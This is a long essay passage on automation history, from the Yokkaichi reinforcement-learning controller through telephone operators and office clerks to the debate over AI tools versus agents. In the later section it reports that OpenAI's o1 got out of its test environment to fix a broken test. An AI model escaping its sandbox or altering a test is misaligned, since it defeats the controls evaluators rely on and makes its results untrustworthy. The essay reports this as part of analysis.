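Engineers failed to automate some control loops by older methods, including those on a distillation tower in Yokkaichi, Japan. The tower purifies butadiene, the raw material for synthetic rubber, which had required close control during the war. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and to use as much waste heat as possible instead of fresh steam. The weather and the composition of the raw material kept changing, and neither PID control nor a more advanced controller could handle both valves well.

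In 2020 the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, began working with the control-system maker Yokogawa on a controller based on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, receives a score for each result and learns which actions tend to score well. Experimenting on a real tower would have been dangerous, so the engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the program there. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, described the next steps in a 2026 talk reported in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. For six months the program only recommended valve settings and operators typed in those they accepted, as with the operator guides that refineries had used in the 1950s.

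The engineers then closed the loop, and the program ran the two valves for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Nobody had to take over, and all the tower's product met its specification. Over the following year the program kept working through a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C, and it used about 40 percent less steam than manual control. The two companies announced its formal adoption in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). By 2026 it had been running for more than four years.

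The plant's owner reported these results, but Sakura presented them at a Yokogawa conference and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. The 40 percent saving applies to one tower where people had been adjusting the valves by hand, so the saving should be smaller at a plant with a good automatic controller. Even so, four years of routine use is much stronger evidence than a trial, because ENEOS Materials could have gone back to manual control at any time.

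Operators still run the rest of the process and can stop the program. The plant's ordinary alarms remain active, as do its interlocks, which automatically block dangerous actions. Fixed rules limit what the program can do to the valves. Sakura's principle was that the AI should never be "the only safety barrier".

During the 35-day run, several operators phoned a member of the plant's staff to ask whether they could stop the AI, according to interviews in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. They had a stop button but still felt they should ask permission to use it. They were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they would not have thought of. Staff said that operators had since become comfortable with it, and that people could learn from its methods. The calls illustrate Bainbridge's problem, since the operators could see that the tower was behaving well but could not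 tell whether an unfamiliar move was clever or mistaken.

The motives seem mostly economic. ENEOS Materials wanted to save steam, and the plant's staff said that everyone wanted to be rid of the constant valve adjustments. The company deliberately left alone the loops that PID already controlled well, which it would have had less reason to do if it were trying to remove operators' discretion in general. The steam figures do not account for operators' lost practice. If the program fails, someone will again have to adjust those two valves every 15 minutes, and after four years fewer operators will have done it recently.

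On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa made its AI control method a standard function of CENTUM, its main control system, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). Other plants can now buy the method more easily, and operators monitor it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop.

The German chemical company Evonik has kept its AI in open loop, meaning that the software recommends settings on a screen and the operator decides whether to use them. At plants in Marl and Antwerp, its engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained models to reproduce the results in seconds. Evonik reported in November 2026 that the first applications had cut steam use per tonne of product by about 6 percent, with operators still in control. That is less than the saving at Yokkaichi, but the Evonik and Yokkaichi plants started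 from different methods of control, so the figures don't show what Evonik would gain by closing the loop.

Honeywell's plans go further than either. In June 2026 it demonstrated a system at a petrochemical plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents deal with abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) presents the system as an answer to the retirement of experienced staff. Each operator would be responsible for more of the plant, and less experienced people could run it as well as a veteran. This economic case for needing less skill is close to the one Babbage made in 1832. The system was still a proof of concept in June, and the plant's owner planned further work before deciding how widely to use it. If the agents handle the everyday upsets, new operators will get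 little practice at doing so, and by Bainbridge's reasoning they will need more simulator training than the veterans they replace.

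## Telephone exchanges and offices, 1890s–2000s: where the operator disappeared and where clerks kept deciding

Refineries kept operators in the control room, but telephone companies removed most of theirs from the switchboard. AT&T, which ran most American telephones, no longer needed operators to connect local calls after Santa Catalina Island, off California, changed to dial service on 4 June 1978. Computers entered offices in the same decades, but clerks kept making many decisions that designers had hoped to program. Much of the difference came from how exceptions to the routine were handled, because a telephone company could pass most of them to its customers and an accounts office could not.

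### From a spoken request to a dialled number

In a manual exchange, a lamp lit on the switchboard when a subscriber picked up the telephone. An operator asked for the number and plugged a cord into the right socket. In a large city, this "A" operator usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone. An A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times, and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who were unsure how to reach someone.

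Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. In later versions the caller used a dial. If someone dials 4275, the dial sends four electrical pulses for the first digit, which lift a switch at the exchange to its fourth row of contacts, where it finds a free line to a second switch. Two more pulses lift that switch to its second row, where it finds a free line to the final switch. The final switch has a hundred contacts, one for each telephone it serves, arranged in ten rows of ten. Seven pulses lift it to the seventh row, and five turn it to the fifth contact, which connects to the line the caller wants.

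A caller could ask for "the doctor on Elm Street", and the operator could work out who was meant. An automatic switch needed every digit in the right order. Dialling therefore moved work to the customer, who now had to look up the number, enter it correctly and try again if the line was busy.

Before callers in cities with several exchanges could dial for themselves, AT&T had to print letters beside the digits on the dial. Telephone numbers in these cities began with the name of the exchange, which nobody could enter with digits alone. A caller who wanted Main 4275 dialled M, A and I, which shared holes with 6, 2 and 4, and then the four digits. Telephone companies used newspapers, radio, cinema previews and demonstrations to teach people to dial. Some customers were annoyed at having to place their own calls.

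A caller who reached the wrong person knew at once and could redial, so the loss from a failure (L in the Background's rule) was a few seconds of the customer's time. By contrast, a wrong instruction on John Glavin's boring mill sent a drill flying across the shop. Callers could also recognise most exceptions themselves and ask for an operator when they needed a long-distance line, a number they didn't know or help in an emergency.

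### Why AT&T took so long

AT&T tested automatic switches in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved much money nor gave better service. In 1917 its engineers recommended the switches for large cities with several exchanges, and in November 1919 AT&T opened its first dial exchange, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of its system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), the economists Feigenbaum and Gross trace the delay to two causes.

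Much of the telephone business depended on the operator. Without an A operator on each call, the company needed new ways to monitor calls and help confused callers. It also needed new telephones, numbers, directories and sometimes buildings, and state regulators had to approve any change in rates. Preparing an exchange typically took two to three years.

In the economists' model, a firm that mechanises one task but leaves the surrounding tasks designed for people loses money if the mismatch costs more than the machine saves. Suppose, with invented figures, that automatic switching saves 10 cents a call, but the mismatch with manual billing and old directories costs 12 cents. The company would lose 2 cents a call even if the switches were free. It could gain only by changing the other tasks too, and the savings would then have to pay for all the new equipment.

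The other cause was the size of the market. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for a thousand subscribers and about 50 million for ten thousand. Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual service as roughly proportional to this number, so a market ten times as large would save a hundred times as much from automatic switching.

That probably overstates the effect, because operators connected only the calls people made. If ten times as many subscribers made ten times as many calls, and each call needed two operators instead of one, the work would grow twentyfold. But manual service did become more expensive per call as a city grew, which could justify automatic switches in Chicago long before they paid off in a small town. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the economists' sample had at least some dial service, compared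 with 7 percent of those below the 500 largest.

Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia's changeover lasted from 1912 to 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the long delay was not unique to a private American monopoly.

### Was AT&T trying to weaken its operators?

In April 1919, telephone operators in New England struck for six days, stopped most of the region's telephone service and won a raise, as the historian Stephen Norwood recounts in *Labor's Flaming Youth* (1990). The strike gave AT&T some reason to replace operators, and the company's automatic exchange in Norfolk opened seven months later. But AT&T's engineers had recommended automatic switching in 1917, so the strike can at most have strengthened a decision the company had already made.

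Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) ran a better test in *Answering the Call of Automation*, using newspapers and company records to date the arrival of dial service in nearly 3,000 cities. Cities whose operators had unionised by 1920 were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940 than otherwise similar cities. Feigenbaum and Gross give this difference little weight because population had nearly ten times the explanatory power of any other variable. They also point out that company unions had replaced the independent ones by the early 1920s, before most cities switched to dial.

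The difference is still large relative to the average, since only 13 percent of all the cities had dial service by 1940. Managers may have given unionised cities somewhat higher priority. But a history of strikes had no clear effect, and among the cities that switched to dial, unionised ones did not reliably switch earlier. Labour control could have affected a few close decisions, much as it did for the engineer who told Michael Piore he "would mechanize anyway", but it doesn't explain the general pattern.

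AT&T said it was switching to dial service because it was running out of suitable operators and having to pay them more. Operator turnover reached 40 percent a year, and one writer warned in 1930 that AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T partly created this shortage, since it wanted young, single women and hired no Black operators until after 1940. Cities where more young women already had jobs did not get dial service sooner, so a generally tight local labour market was probably not the cause.

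Regulators let AT&T earn a return on its capital, so expensive switches could help it justify higher rates, and newspapers often reported a rate increase when dial service arrived. The company could therefore gain from mechanising an exchange even where the saving in wages was modest. Cost and growth explain the choice to mechanise better than labour control does, but the relevant cost was AT&T's own under regulation, which could differ from the cost to society.

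### What happened to the operators

After a city changed to dial, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent. Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women from one census to the next, using family trees on a genealogy website to trace those who had changed their names at marriage. They compared operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

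Operators whose city switched to automatic exchanges were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators at the next census, about a third below the rate otherwise expected. Many would have left the job anyway. Women over 25 lost the most and were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any paid work. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Employment was no lower among the next generation of young women, because offices and restaurants hired more of them.

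A government survey published in 1933 found similar hardship among 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found other work, and 27 had done neither. Many had been unemployed for a time, and many of those with new jobs earned less than before.

The operators who stayed handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. They tended to be older and more experienced, since the easier calls were now automated. Businesses outside the telephone industry employed 2,400 switchboard operators in 1910 and 41,000 in 1940. A caller to a hotel or hospital often knew who they wanted to reach but not the extension, so someone still had to interpret the request.

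### The typing pool and the personal computer

In 1964 IBM began selling a typewriter that recorded keystrokes on magnetic tape. A typist could correct a mistake on the tape and have the machine retype the letter, which made it an office version of record-playback. At around $10,000, it was too expensive to sit idle while a secretary spent most of the day on other work.

IBM and office consultants recommended a new division of labour along with the machine. As Thomas Haigh recounts in *Remembering the Office of the Future* (2006), "word processing" at first meant a way of organising typing as much as a piece of equipment. Full-time typists would work in a central pool, taking dictation by telephone, while other secretaries handled filing, calls and appointments for several managers. Employers expected fewer typists to produce more pages, under a supervisor who could count each typist's lines.

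The machine's price was a good reason to share it. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 and lasts five years. If it is available for 2,000 hours a year, each available hour costs $1. An hour of typing then costs $1.25 in equipment in a pool that keeps the machine busy 80 percent of the time, and $5 at a private secretary's desk, where it runs 20 percent of the time.

Counting lines also served the managerial motive and could easily become a way to push typists harder. Hanauer (1981), in *Unionized or Computerized*, described terminals that counted operators' keystrokes and errors and recorded when they left the machine. Hanauer, a former union steward at Boston University, believed management wanted to control every part of the working day. Her article shows what the equipment could do, but its explanation of why employers bought it relies more on general theories of management than on evidence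 about particular employers.

Her figures make it unlikely that employers generally wanted word processors to use against unions. Only 11 percent of clerical workers belonged to a union, and only 6 percent of those in private industry. Those who did could sometimes change the terms of their work. Terminal operators at the insurer Blue Shield in California won limits on speed and production quotas after a strike of four and a half months. A legal services office in Boston agreed that individual secretaries could refuse to work on IBM's new word processors.

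Personal computers removed the main economic argument for the pool. If the machine in the example costs $2,000 instead of $10,000, it costs 25 cents per hour of typing in the pool and $1 at a private desk. A lawyer who has to explain a correction to the pool, wait for the page and check it soon loses time worth more than the 75 cents saved. By the mid-1980s, many people were typing and revising their own drafts.

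The change also put the decisions about a document back with the person who understood it. A pool typist who couldn't read a word or follow an arrow in the margin had to guess or send the page back, while a writer at a keyboard could decide immediately. As with dialling, though, some of the work had only moved to the user. The employer saved a typist's wages but paid a manager or lawyer to type, and seldom recorded that cost as typing.

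Employers could have kept the typing pools for the measurements, but most let typing return to individual desks. This suggests that they valued convenience more than the managerial benefit. Law firms and others with long documents often kept a word-processing department, as one would expect from the economic explanation.

### Programming a whole procedure

In the 1970s computer scientists tried to automate the sequence of steps an office followed to place an order, pay a bill or process an application. Michael Zisman's 1977 doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, for example, described a system called SCOOP that could send a document, wait for a reply and send a reminder if none came. The designer had to write down the office's procedure as a set of events and responses.

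In the summer of 1979, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied how clerks in an accounting office used such procedures. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes how the office paid its suppliers, which was simple on paper. The office kept a copy of each purchase order, the receiving department sent a form listing the goods that had arrived, and the supplier sent an invoice. A clerk compared the three documents, and if they agreed, the office paid the supplier and filed the documents together.

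A supplier sent an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. The receiving form showed that all eight items had come, but the file of paid bills contained invoices only for items 3 and 8. The supplier said the overdue invoice was the last one. The clerk and her supervisor therefore had no record of payment for items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and did not know why the supplier was not asking for the money.

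The supervisor searched the file while the clerk went back over the documents they had. She noticed that the invoice for item 8 was page two of a longer invoice. It listed three units at $156 but $117 of tax, which would imply purchases of $1,950 if the rate were 6 percent. The missing first page must have covered the other four items, and the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to ring the supplier, offer payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for a copy of page one.

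The finished file would look as if the office had followed the procedure step by step. Suchman argues that clerks produce this order through their work, and that the written procedure specifies the result but not fully how to reach it. A program that waited for three matching documents would never have paid this bill, while one that accepted the supplier's invoice would have paid it without checking whether the company owed the money.

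Her colleagues Fikes and Henderson (1980), in *On Supporting the Use of Procedures in Office Work*, give an example based on an actual order for copier supplies. The order form asked for the copier's address, but the copier was on an ocean-going barge, so the clerk wrote down a telephone number that the shipping clerk could ring for the barge's position. The billing clerk also needed the address, to decide whether to charge California sales tax. He rang the number, used his knowledge of the likely delivery date to work out that the barge would be in California, and sent the bill. The shipping clerk rang the number again when the goods were ready.

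The first clerk hadn't known that the billing department used the address for tax. The order succeeded because each clerk understood what the blank space was for and could change the procedure. Fikes and Henderson concluded that an office system should work as the clerk's partner, accepting notes and partial answers, tracking the work and doing the steps it can. They thought designers could never list in advance everything that might affect an office.

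Small chances of failure add up across a procedure's steps. If a procedure has seven steps, each goes as planned 98 percent of the time, and failures are independent, the procedure succeeds in 0.98⁷, or about 87 percent, of cases. A clerk has to handle the other 13 percent. Unlike a telephone caller, the customer usually can't fix the problem by starting again.

But neither study counted how often such cases occurred. Suchman analysed one episode closely, and barges are presumably a small part of the copier market. If 87 percent of invoices match, a program can pay those and send the rest to a clerk, as accounts-payable software later did. There is strong evidence against removing the clerk altogether, but much weaker evidence against automating the routine cases.

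It also suggests a reason the early projects disappointed that does not depend on managers having pursued control too far. Managers did like the idea of planning work centrally, and Suchman traces the designers' assumptions to Frederick Taylor. But an employer who only wanted to process invoices cheaply could have made the same mistake, because when a clerk successfully fixes a problem, the tidy file that results shows little of the judgement involved.

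### Systems meant to leave the decision with the user

In "A Framework for Management Information Systems" (1971), G. Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classified decisions by how much judgement they required. A decision was structured if people had a method for finding the problem, working out the options and choosing among them. A computer could make such a decision. A decision was semi-structured if people had a method for only some of these stages, and unstructured if they had a method for none. For semi-structured and unstructured decisions, Gorry and Scott Morton proposed "decision support systems", which would supply information and calculations to a manager who still made the choice.

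Peter Keen and Scott Morton developed the idea in *Decision Support Systems* (1978). They wanted to improve managers' decisions, even if that saved no labour. One of their examples was a system for investment managers in bank trust departments. It could display a client's holdings in several ways and compare them with other accounts, but the manager decided what to buy and sell.

Cost can explain this choice. Under the rule from the Background, an investment decision has a small n, because few cases are alike, and a large L, because a mistake can lose a client's money. A program that made the decision would be expensive to write and risky to trust. Gorry and Scott Morton expected the boundary to shift as people understood a problem better, as it already had for reordering stock.

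But status may have influenced where designers drew the boundary. Gorry and Scott Morton listed order entry and accounts receivable as structured work. Yet the barge was a problem in order entry, and Suchman's missing page came from accounts payable, the buyer's counterpart to accounts receivable. A clerk's judgement was harder for designers to notice than an investment manager's, which was what the bank paid for. Employers also had no need to take decisions away from managers to control labour, since managers were on their side in bargaining with workers.

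### One imaging system, two floors

"Upstairs, Downstairs" (2002), by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, shows how the same technology can lead to different jobs. It describes a bank's introduction of cheque imaging, in which a machine photographs each cheque so that clerks and software can work from the picture.

Downstairs, where the bank processed deposits, clerks had handled each paper cheque, typed in its amount and checked that the totals balanced. After the bank introduced cheque imaging, software read many of the amounts. Some clerks typed only the amounts it could not read, and others corrected totals that did not balance. The bank needed fewer people for the main task, and the remaining jobs became narrower.

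Upstairs, clerks dealt with exceptions such as overdrafts, stop-payment orders and doubtful signatures. The bank had divided this work by type of exception, so several people might handle one customer's problem. Clerks also spent much of their time finding paper cheques. Managers reorganised the department so that each clerk handled every kind of exception for a particular group of accounts. Imaging made this easier because any clerk could call up the cheque on a screen. The new job required more knowledge of the bank's rules and more problem-solving.

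The bank gained upstairs by making one clerk responsible for a whole account. Under the old arrangement, if a customer stopped payment on a cheque that would also overdraw the account, one clerk might charge an overdraft fee while another cancelled the cheque that caused it. A single clerk can see that the stop order removes the overdraft. Typing one cheque's amount downstairs rarely affects the next cheque, so the bank lost little by dividing that work.

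Autor, Levy and Murnane conclude that computers took over tasks that followed explicit rules, but that managers still had to choose how to combine the remaining tasks. The economic motive fits the changes on both floors. A manager who mainly wanted to deskill clerks would have had little reason to broaden the jobs upstairs, and American banks had almost no unions to weaken. This is one bank, so we can't infer from it how often managers make similar choices, but it does support the claim that people keep broader jobs when the exceptions they handle depend on one another. Clerks downstairs also handled exceptions, but these were amounts the software could not read, and each took only a few keystrokes.

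### Information for the worker or about the worker

Shoshana Zuboff, of the Harvard Business School, had described a similar choice in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), which drew on several years of visits to paper mills, insurance offices and other workplaces. Managers could use computers to "automate", replacing people's effort and skill. But a computer that controls a process also records what the process is doing. Managers could "informate" the work by giving workers this information and teaching them to act on it.

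At one mill, operators received continuous information about production costs and used it to find savings. Some managers were uneasy because analysing costs had been their job. In insurance offices, many clerks found that new systems left them little to do except enter data. Zuboff asked them to draw their work before and after the change, and the later pictures often showed someone alone in front of a screen.

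At the mill, better decisions by operators would benefit the company but could threaten a supervisor's standing. If the supervisor keeps the data from the operators, the company may lose money even though senior management never chose to give up profit for control. Zuboff's interviews are good evidence that some managers felt this threat, but they do not measure how much output companies lost because of it.

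Managers could also use the records to watch workers. In the early 1980s the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) replaced 63 offices for collecting overdue taxes with 20 computerised ones, and cut the staff from 5,000 to 2,500. Computers chose the next case, connected the calls and timed the employees. In 1985 the new offices collected 40 percent more than the old ones had in 1982, with 48 percent less labour. The saving is large enough to explain the investment without assuming that managers wanted more control over workers, though it came from the reorganisation as well as the computers.

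Chalykoff and Nohria (1998), in *Office Productivity in Computerized Settings*, compared the 20 offices, which had the same equipment and did the same work, over 21 months. One of the statistics managers watched was the time an employee spent on each call, which averaged about four and a half minutes. Offices with shorter calls dealt with more taxpayers per hour but did not clearly close more cases. One manager said his office had stopped emphasising call length and now encouraged staff to complete a taxpayer's financial statement on the first call, which saved one or two later calls.

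The statistic could mislead because an employee who settles a case in one eight-minute call looks slower than one who needs three four-minute calls, even though the first spends four minutes less in total. If the manager had wanted control for its own sake, he could have kept the target. He dropped it, like the firm in the Background that misjudges a cost and changes course when it learns more.

Offices whose employees reported more feedback on their performance closed more cases, as did offices with more experienced staff. Chalykoff and Nohria infer that automation had not deskilled the job. But they did not compare the skill needed before and after the change, and experience could still have helped in a job that had become simpler. Their result for feedback is also less secure because, although they had 420 monthly observations, they measured feedback with a single questionnaire and gave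 each office one score for the whole period. Offices with more part-time workers closed more cases per hour, although managers had blamed part-time contracts for poor morale and turnover.

### Which technologies move decisions down

The IRS computers gave employees information and also gave managers information about the employees' work. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tried to separate these functions in "The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization" (2014). They started with a theory of management by exception, in which workers solve common problems and pass unusual ones to a manager.

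Whether a worker should learn to solve a problem depends on how often it comes up. If it occurs f times a year, asking a manager costs h each time, and learning the answer costs c a year, it pays to learn when

f × h > c

Suppose a problem occurs ten times a year, and a worker can either ask a manager each time for $30 or learn to handle it for $200. Asking would cost $300 a year, so the worker should learn. If electronic messages cut the cost of asking to $10, the total falls to $100 and the manager should decide. If a good database then cuts the cost of learning to $50, the decision should return to the worker. Technology therefore moves decisions down to workers when it makes information cheaper and up to managers when it makes communication cheaper.

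Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in a survey of American and European manufacturing firms. Plant managers had more autonomy where the firm used software that combined information on production, stock and orders. Production workers had more autonomy where the plant used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy where firms had internal data networks, which make it easier to consult headquarters.

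The theory can explain much of what happened in offices without assuming conflict between workers and employers. The bank's images made it easy for an upstairs clerk to see everything about an account, so one person could decide. But the survey compares firms that chose their own technology. A company that already trusts its workers may be more likely to buy them good information systems, and one that prefers central control may invest in a network to exercise it.

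Feigenbaum and Gross found that after a city changed over to dial switching, its telephone company employed about 30 percent fewer people but slightly more managers, so each manager supervised fewer workers. Supervisors who had watched long rows of operators connect similar calls had little left to supervise, because automatic switches now made those connections.

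## The argument over AI tools and AI agents, 2012–2026: does competition favour autonomy?

In the older cases, employers decided job by job how to automate. Since 2012, writers on AI have argued about the same choice in general, at first about systems not yet built. A bounded tool is an AI system that does a limited task on request and leaves the next step to a person. An AI agent takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out the steps itself. Several of these writers expect competition to push firms towards agents. If they are right, an employer's motives matter less than they did at General Electric or AT&T, because a firm that kept its operators would lose to one that didn't.

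### An AI that only advises

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about highly intelligent AI pursuing goals harmful to people. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect AI that only gives advice. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another.

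Karnofsky described both kinds of AI as programs that first calculate which action would do best on some measure. A tool then shows the user a summary of the calculation, while an agent carries out the action. An early reply, *Tools versus agents*, applied these definitions to an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI might come up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. A person who reads both will pick the cure, but an agent will carry out whichever plan scores higher.

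Process engineers had long used this distinction under other names. The computers that printed "operator guides" for refineries were tools in Karnofsky's sense, and closed-loop computers were agents, at least for the few valves they controlled. At the butadiene plant at Yokkaichi, the program recommended valve settings for six months before anyone let it move the valves. This supports Karnofsky's premise that engineers can separate recommending an action from taking it, but it also shows how easily a company can turn a tool into an agent.

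Karnofsky also assumed that users could judge the advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern repeats a warning from Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most. Gwern adds that users check less as they come to trust the system. Bainbridge had the same doubt about operators who approve a computer's decisions. If thousands of drivers follow the same directions, the advice also changes the traffic, so a popular tool acts on the world through its users.

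### Gwern's case for agents

Karnofsky's remaining premise was that advice would be nearly as useful as action. Gwern mainly attacks this premise in an essay that was online by 2017 and has grown since. Gwern points out that people who ask for directions want to arrive, and would rather not drive at all.

The economic part of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up some steps of a process can't reduce the total time below what the other steps take. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, a faster program can therefore at most double the system's speed.

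Suppose an AI takes 10 minutes to draft an insurance decision and a clerk takes 5 minutes to check it. Removing the clerk would cut the job from 15 minutes to 10. If a later AI writes the draft in 6 seconds, removing the clerk would cut the job from 5 minutes 6 seconds to 6 seconds, because the check now takes 98 percent of the time.

The clerk costs no more than before, though. At $30 an hour, five minutes of checking costs $2.50 whichever AI wrote the draft. Ignoring delay, the firm gains by dropping the check only if the expected loss from mistakes the clerk would have caught (pL in the Background's rule) is less than $2.50. If a mistake costs $500, the AI must make fewer than one such mistake in 200 decisions. If it costs $50,000, the limit is one in 20,000. Greater accuracy strengthens the case for autonomy everywhere, but greater speed does so only if delay is expensive or the firm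 can't find enough people to check.

Gwern's best examples meet one of those conditions. Delay is expensive in high-frequency trading, where firms buy and sell within fractions of a second. In the American drone programme, the Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its aircraft, and Gwern reports signs that the pilots' approval was becoming a formality. The military can also pay for autonomy that would be too expensive for a commercial buyer, as the Air Force did with numerical control.

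Trading also shows the danger of autonomy. In 2012 a faulty program at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern says this is unsurprising, since a firm that removes people to gain speed has few left who can notice a fault and stop it.

Gwern also argues that people eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players use chess programs during the game. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by choosing among several programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. This is good evidence about a game with fixed rules, where no move can create a situation the program's designers didn't provide for, but weaker evidence about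 an accounts office like the one Suchman studied.

Gwern's remark that human error now causes most airline accidents is even weaker. Accident records leave out the flights on which a pilot noticed a fault and landed safely, so they can't show whether pilots prevent more accidents than they cause.

The other half of the essay is about learning. A tool learns from the data people give it, while an agent can choose what to try next. For example, an engineer who wants to find the whole degree between 1 and 1,000 at which a seal fails needs about ten tests if each one is at the middle of the remaining range. If the engineer has to fix the list of tests in advance, it takes 999 to be sure of the answer. Gwern gives real examples of the same advantage, such as clinical trials that stop as soon as the results are clear.

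Gwern offers a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it has every option a tool has and more. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when action is unhelpful. Until it has that data, it learns from mistakes whose consequences somebody has to bear, unless engineers can train it in a simulator, as they did at Yokkaichi.

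The argument that competition favours autonomy holds only where failures do little harm, exceptions are rare, or buyers will pay for speed. Arma's automatic lathe had a large advantage in speed, but nobody ordered it. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects that "the pressure will always be there."

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether firms would gain much from a single, all-purpose agent. He pointed out that customers want particular services, such as a translation or a spacecraft design, and no one service needs every ability. Developers could build a system for each task, including the task of developing new systems. Together these systems could do anything a general agent could, while people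 tested the parts separately and set the goals.

Drexler also disputed that competition makes AI harder to contain. A developer who optimises a system for a bounded task will remove whatever doesn't help with that task, because it wastes computing power. Products also don't each have to learn from their own actions. A company that pools the experience of a thousand self-driving cars gathers it a thousand times as fast as one car could, and spreads the cost of training across all of them.

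He accepted Gwern's point about speed for what he called tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. But he argued that strategic decisions leave time to deliberate, and that an AI able to make an excellent decision could instead propose several excellent options. He therefore expected senior decision makers to keep their authority without falling behind their competitors.

The office cases support that forecast, though partly for a reason Drexler does not discuss. Gorry and Scott Morton proposed systems that advised managers, but classed order entry as work a computer could decide. Senior people choose what the firm buys, so they are well placed to keep decisions for themselves. Clerks and machinists seldom have that power, so Drexler's argument gives little reason to expect them to keep their decisions unless their judgement is clearly worth its cost.

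Gwern and Drexler also differ more in vocabulary than in substance. Drexler's services include "stable, task-focused agents". An AI that diagnoses a software fault, writes the repair and tests it is an agent by the definition used here, but Drexler could still count it as a bounded service. He admitted that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that a group of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He objected to a single self-modifying system with broad goals of its own, which few employers need in order to automate a job.

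### What later systems bore out

Developers built the language models that followed differently from how Gwern had described. They trained systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict text that people had already written, and the models did not choose their own data or run experiments. This counts against the premise that a system must act to become highly capable. But GPT-3 imitated agents so well that Gwern took more seriously the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool, which he had thought mostly theoretical. Within weeks of GPT-3's release, programmers were connecting it to a command line so that it could run instructions on a computer.

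Reinforcement learning, the method Gwern had emphasised, later became important. OpenAI used it to train o1, a 2024 model that works through problems at length before answering. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The supplement treats this as evidence that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven and more like agents.

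Drexler had predicted that stronger optimisation would keep a system to its task. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. A developer who rewards correct translations has no reason to produce a system that takes initiative, but one who rewards solving a problem, however many steps it takes, will favour a system that gets round obstacles. In the o1 episode, the model could also have done no more than write down what it proposed to do if nobody had let it run commands. Developers can therefore still maintain Karnofsky's separation if they want to.

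Drexler correctly predicted that developers would break work into tasks and connect separate components, such as search engines and programs for running code. He was less accurate about what the components would be. In 2019 he found it hard to imagine developers giving a generic system all the tasks of a field like medical research to learn. Developers have since built models that can translate, write software and discuss a medical paper, so one model now supplies many of the services he expected from specialised systems. By 2026 companies were selling both bounded tools and agents, often with the same model inside, so the choice between them depends more on what the system is permitted to do than on the technology.

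### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, tried to measure what a whole economy would lose by refusing agents. Tobias Sytsma, of the American research organisation RAND, compared a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can do any job a person can. In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α (A·L)^(1−α)

Here K is physical capital, L is the number of human workers and A is the level of technology. Sytsma sets α, which governs how much output depends on capital, at 0.35. Agent World adds AI workers:

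Y = K^α [A·(L + ωN)]^(1−α)

N is the number of agents, and each does the work of ω people. If there is one agent for every worker and ω is 1, effective labour doubles and output rises by 57 percent (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57), before any change in capital or technology.

Human population grows slowly, but the number of agents grows with the stock of computers. Sytsma lets the economy invest between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP a year in computing, while the price of computing falls by 15 percent a year towards a floor. Agents also do research, which raises A, whereas in Tool World AI can only make human researchers more productive. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and an economy with enough agents can overcome this by adding researchers.

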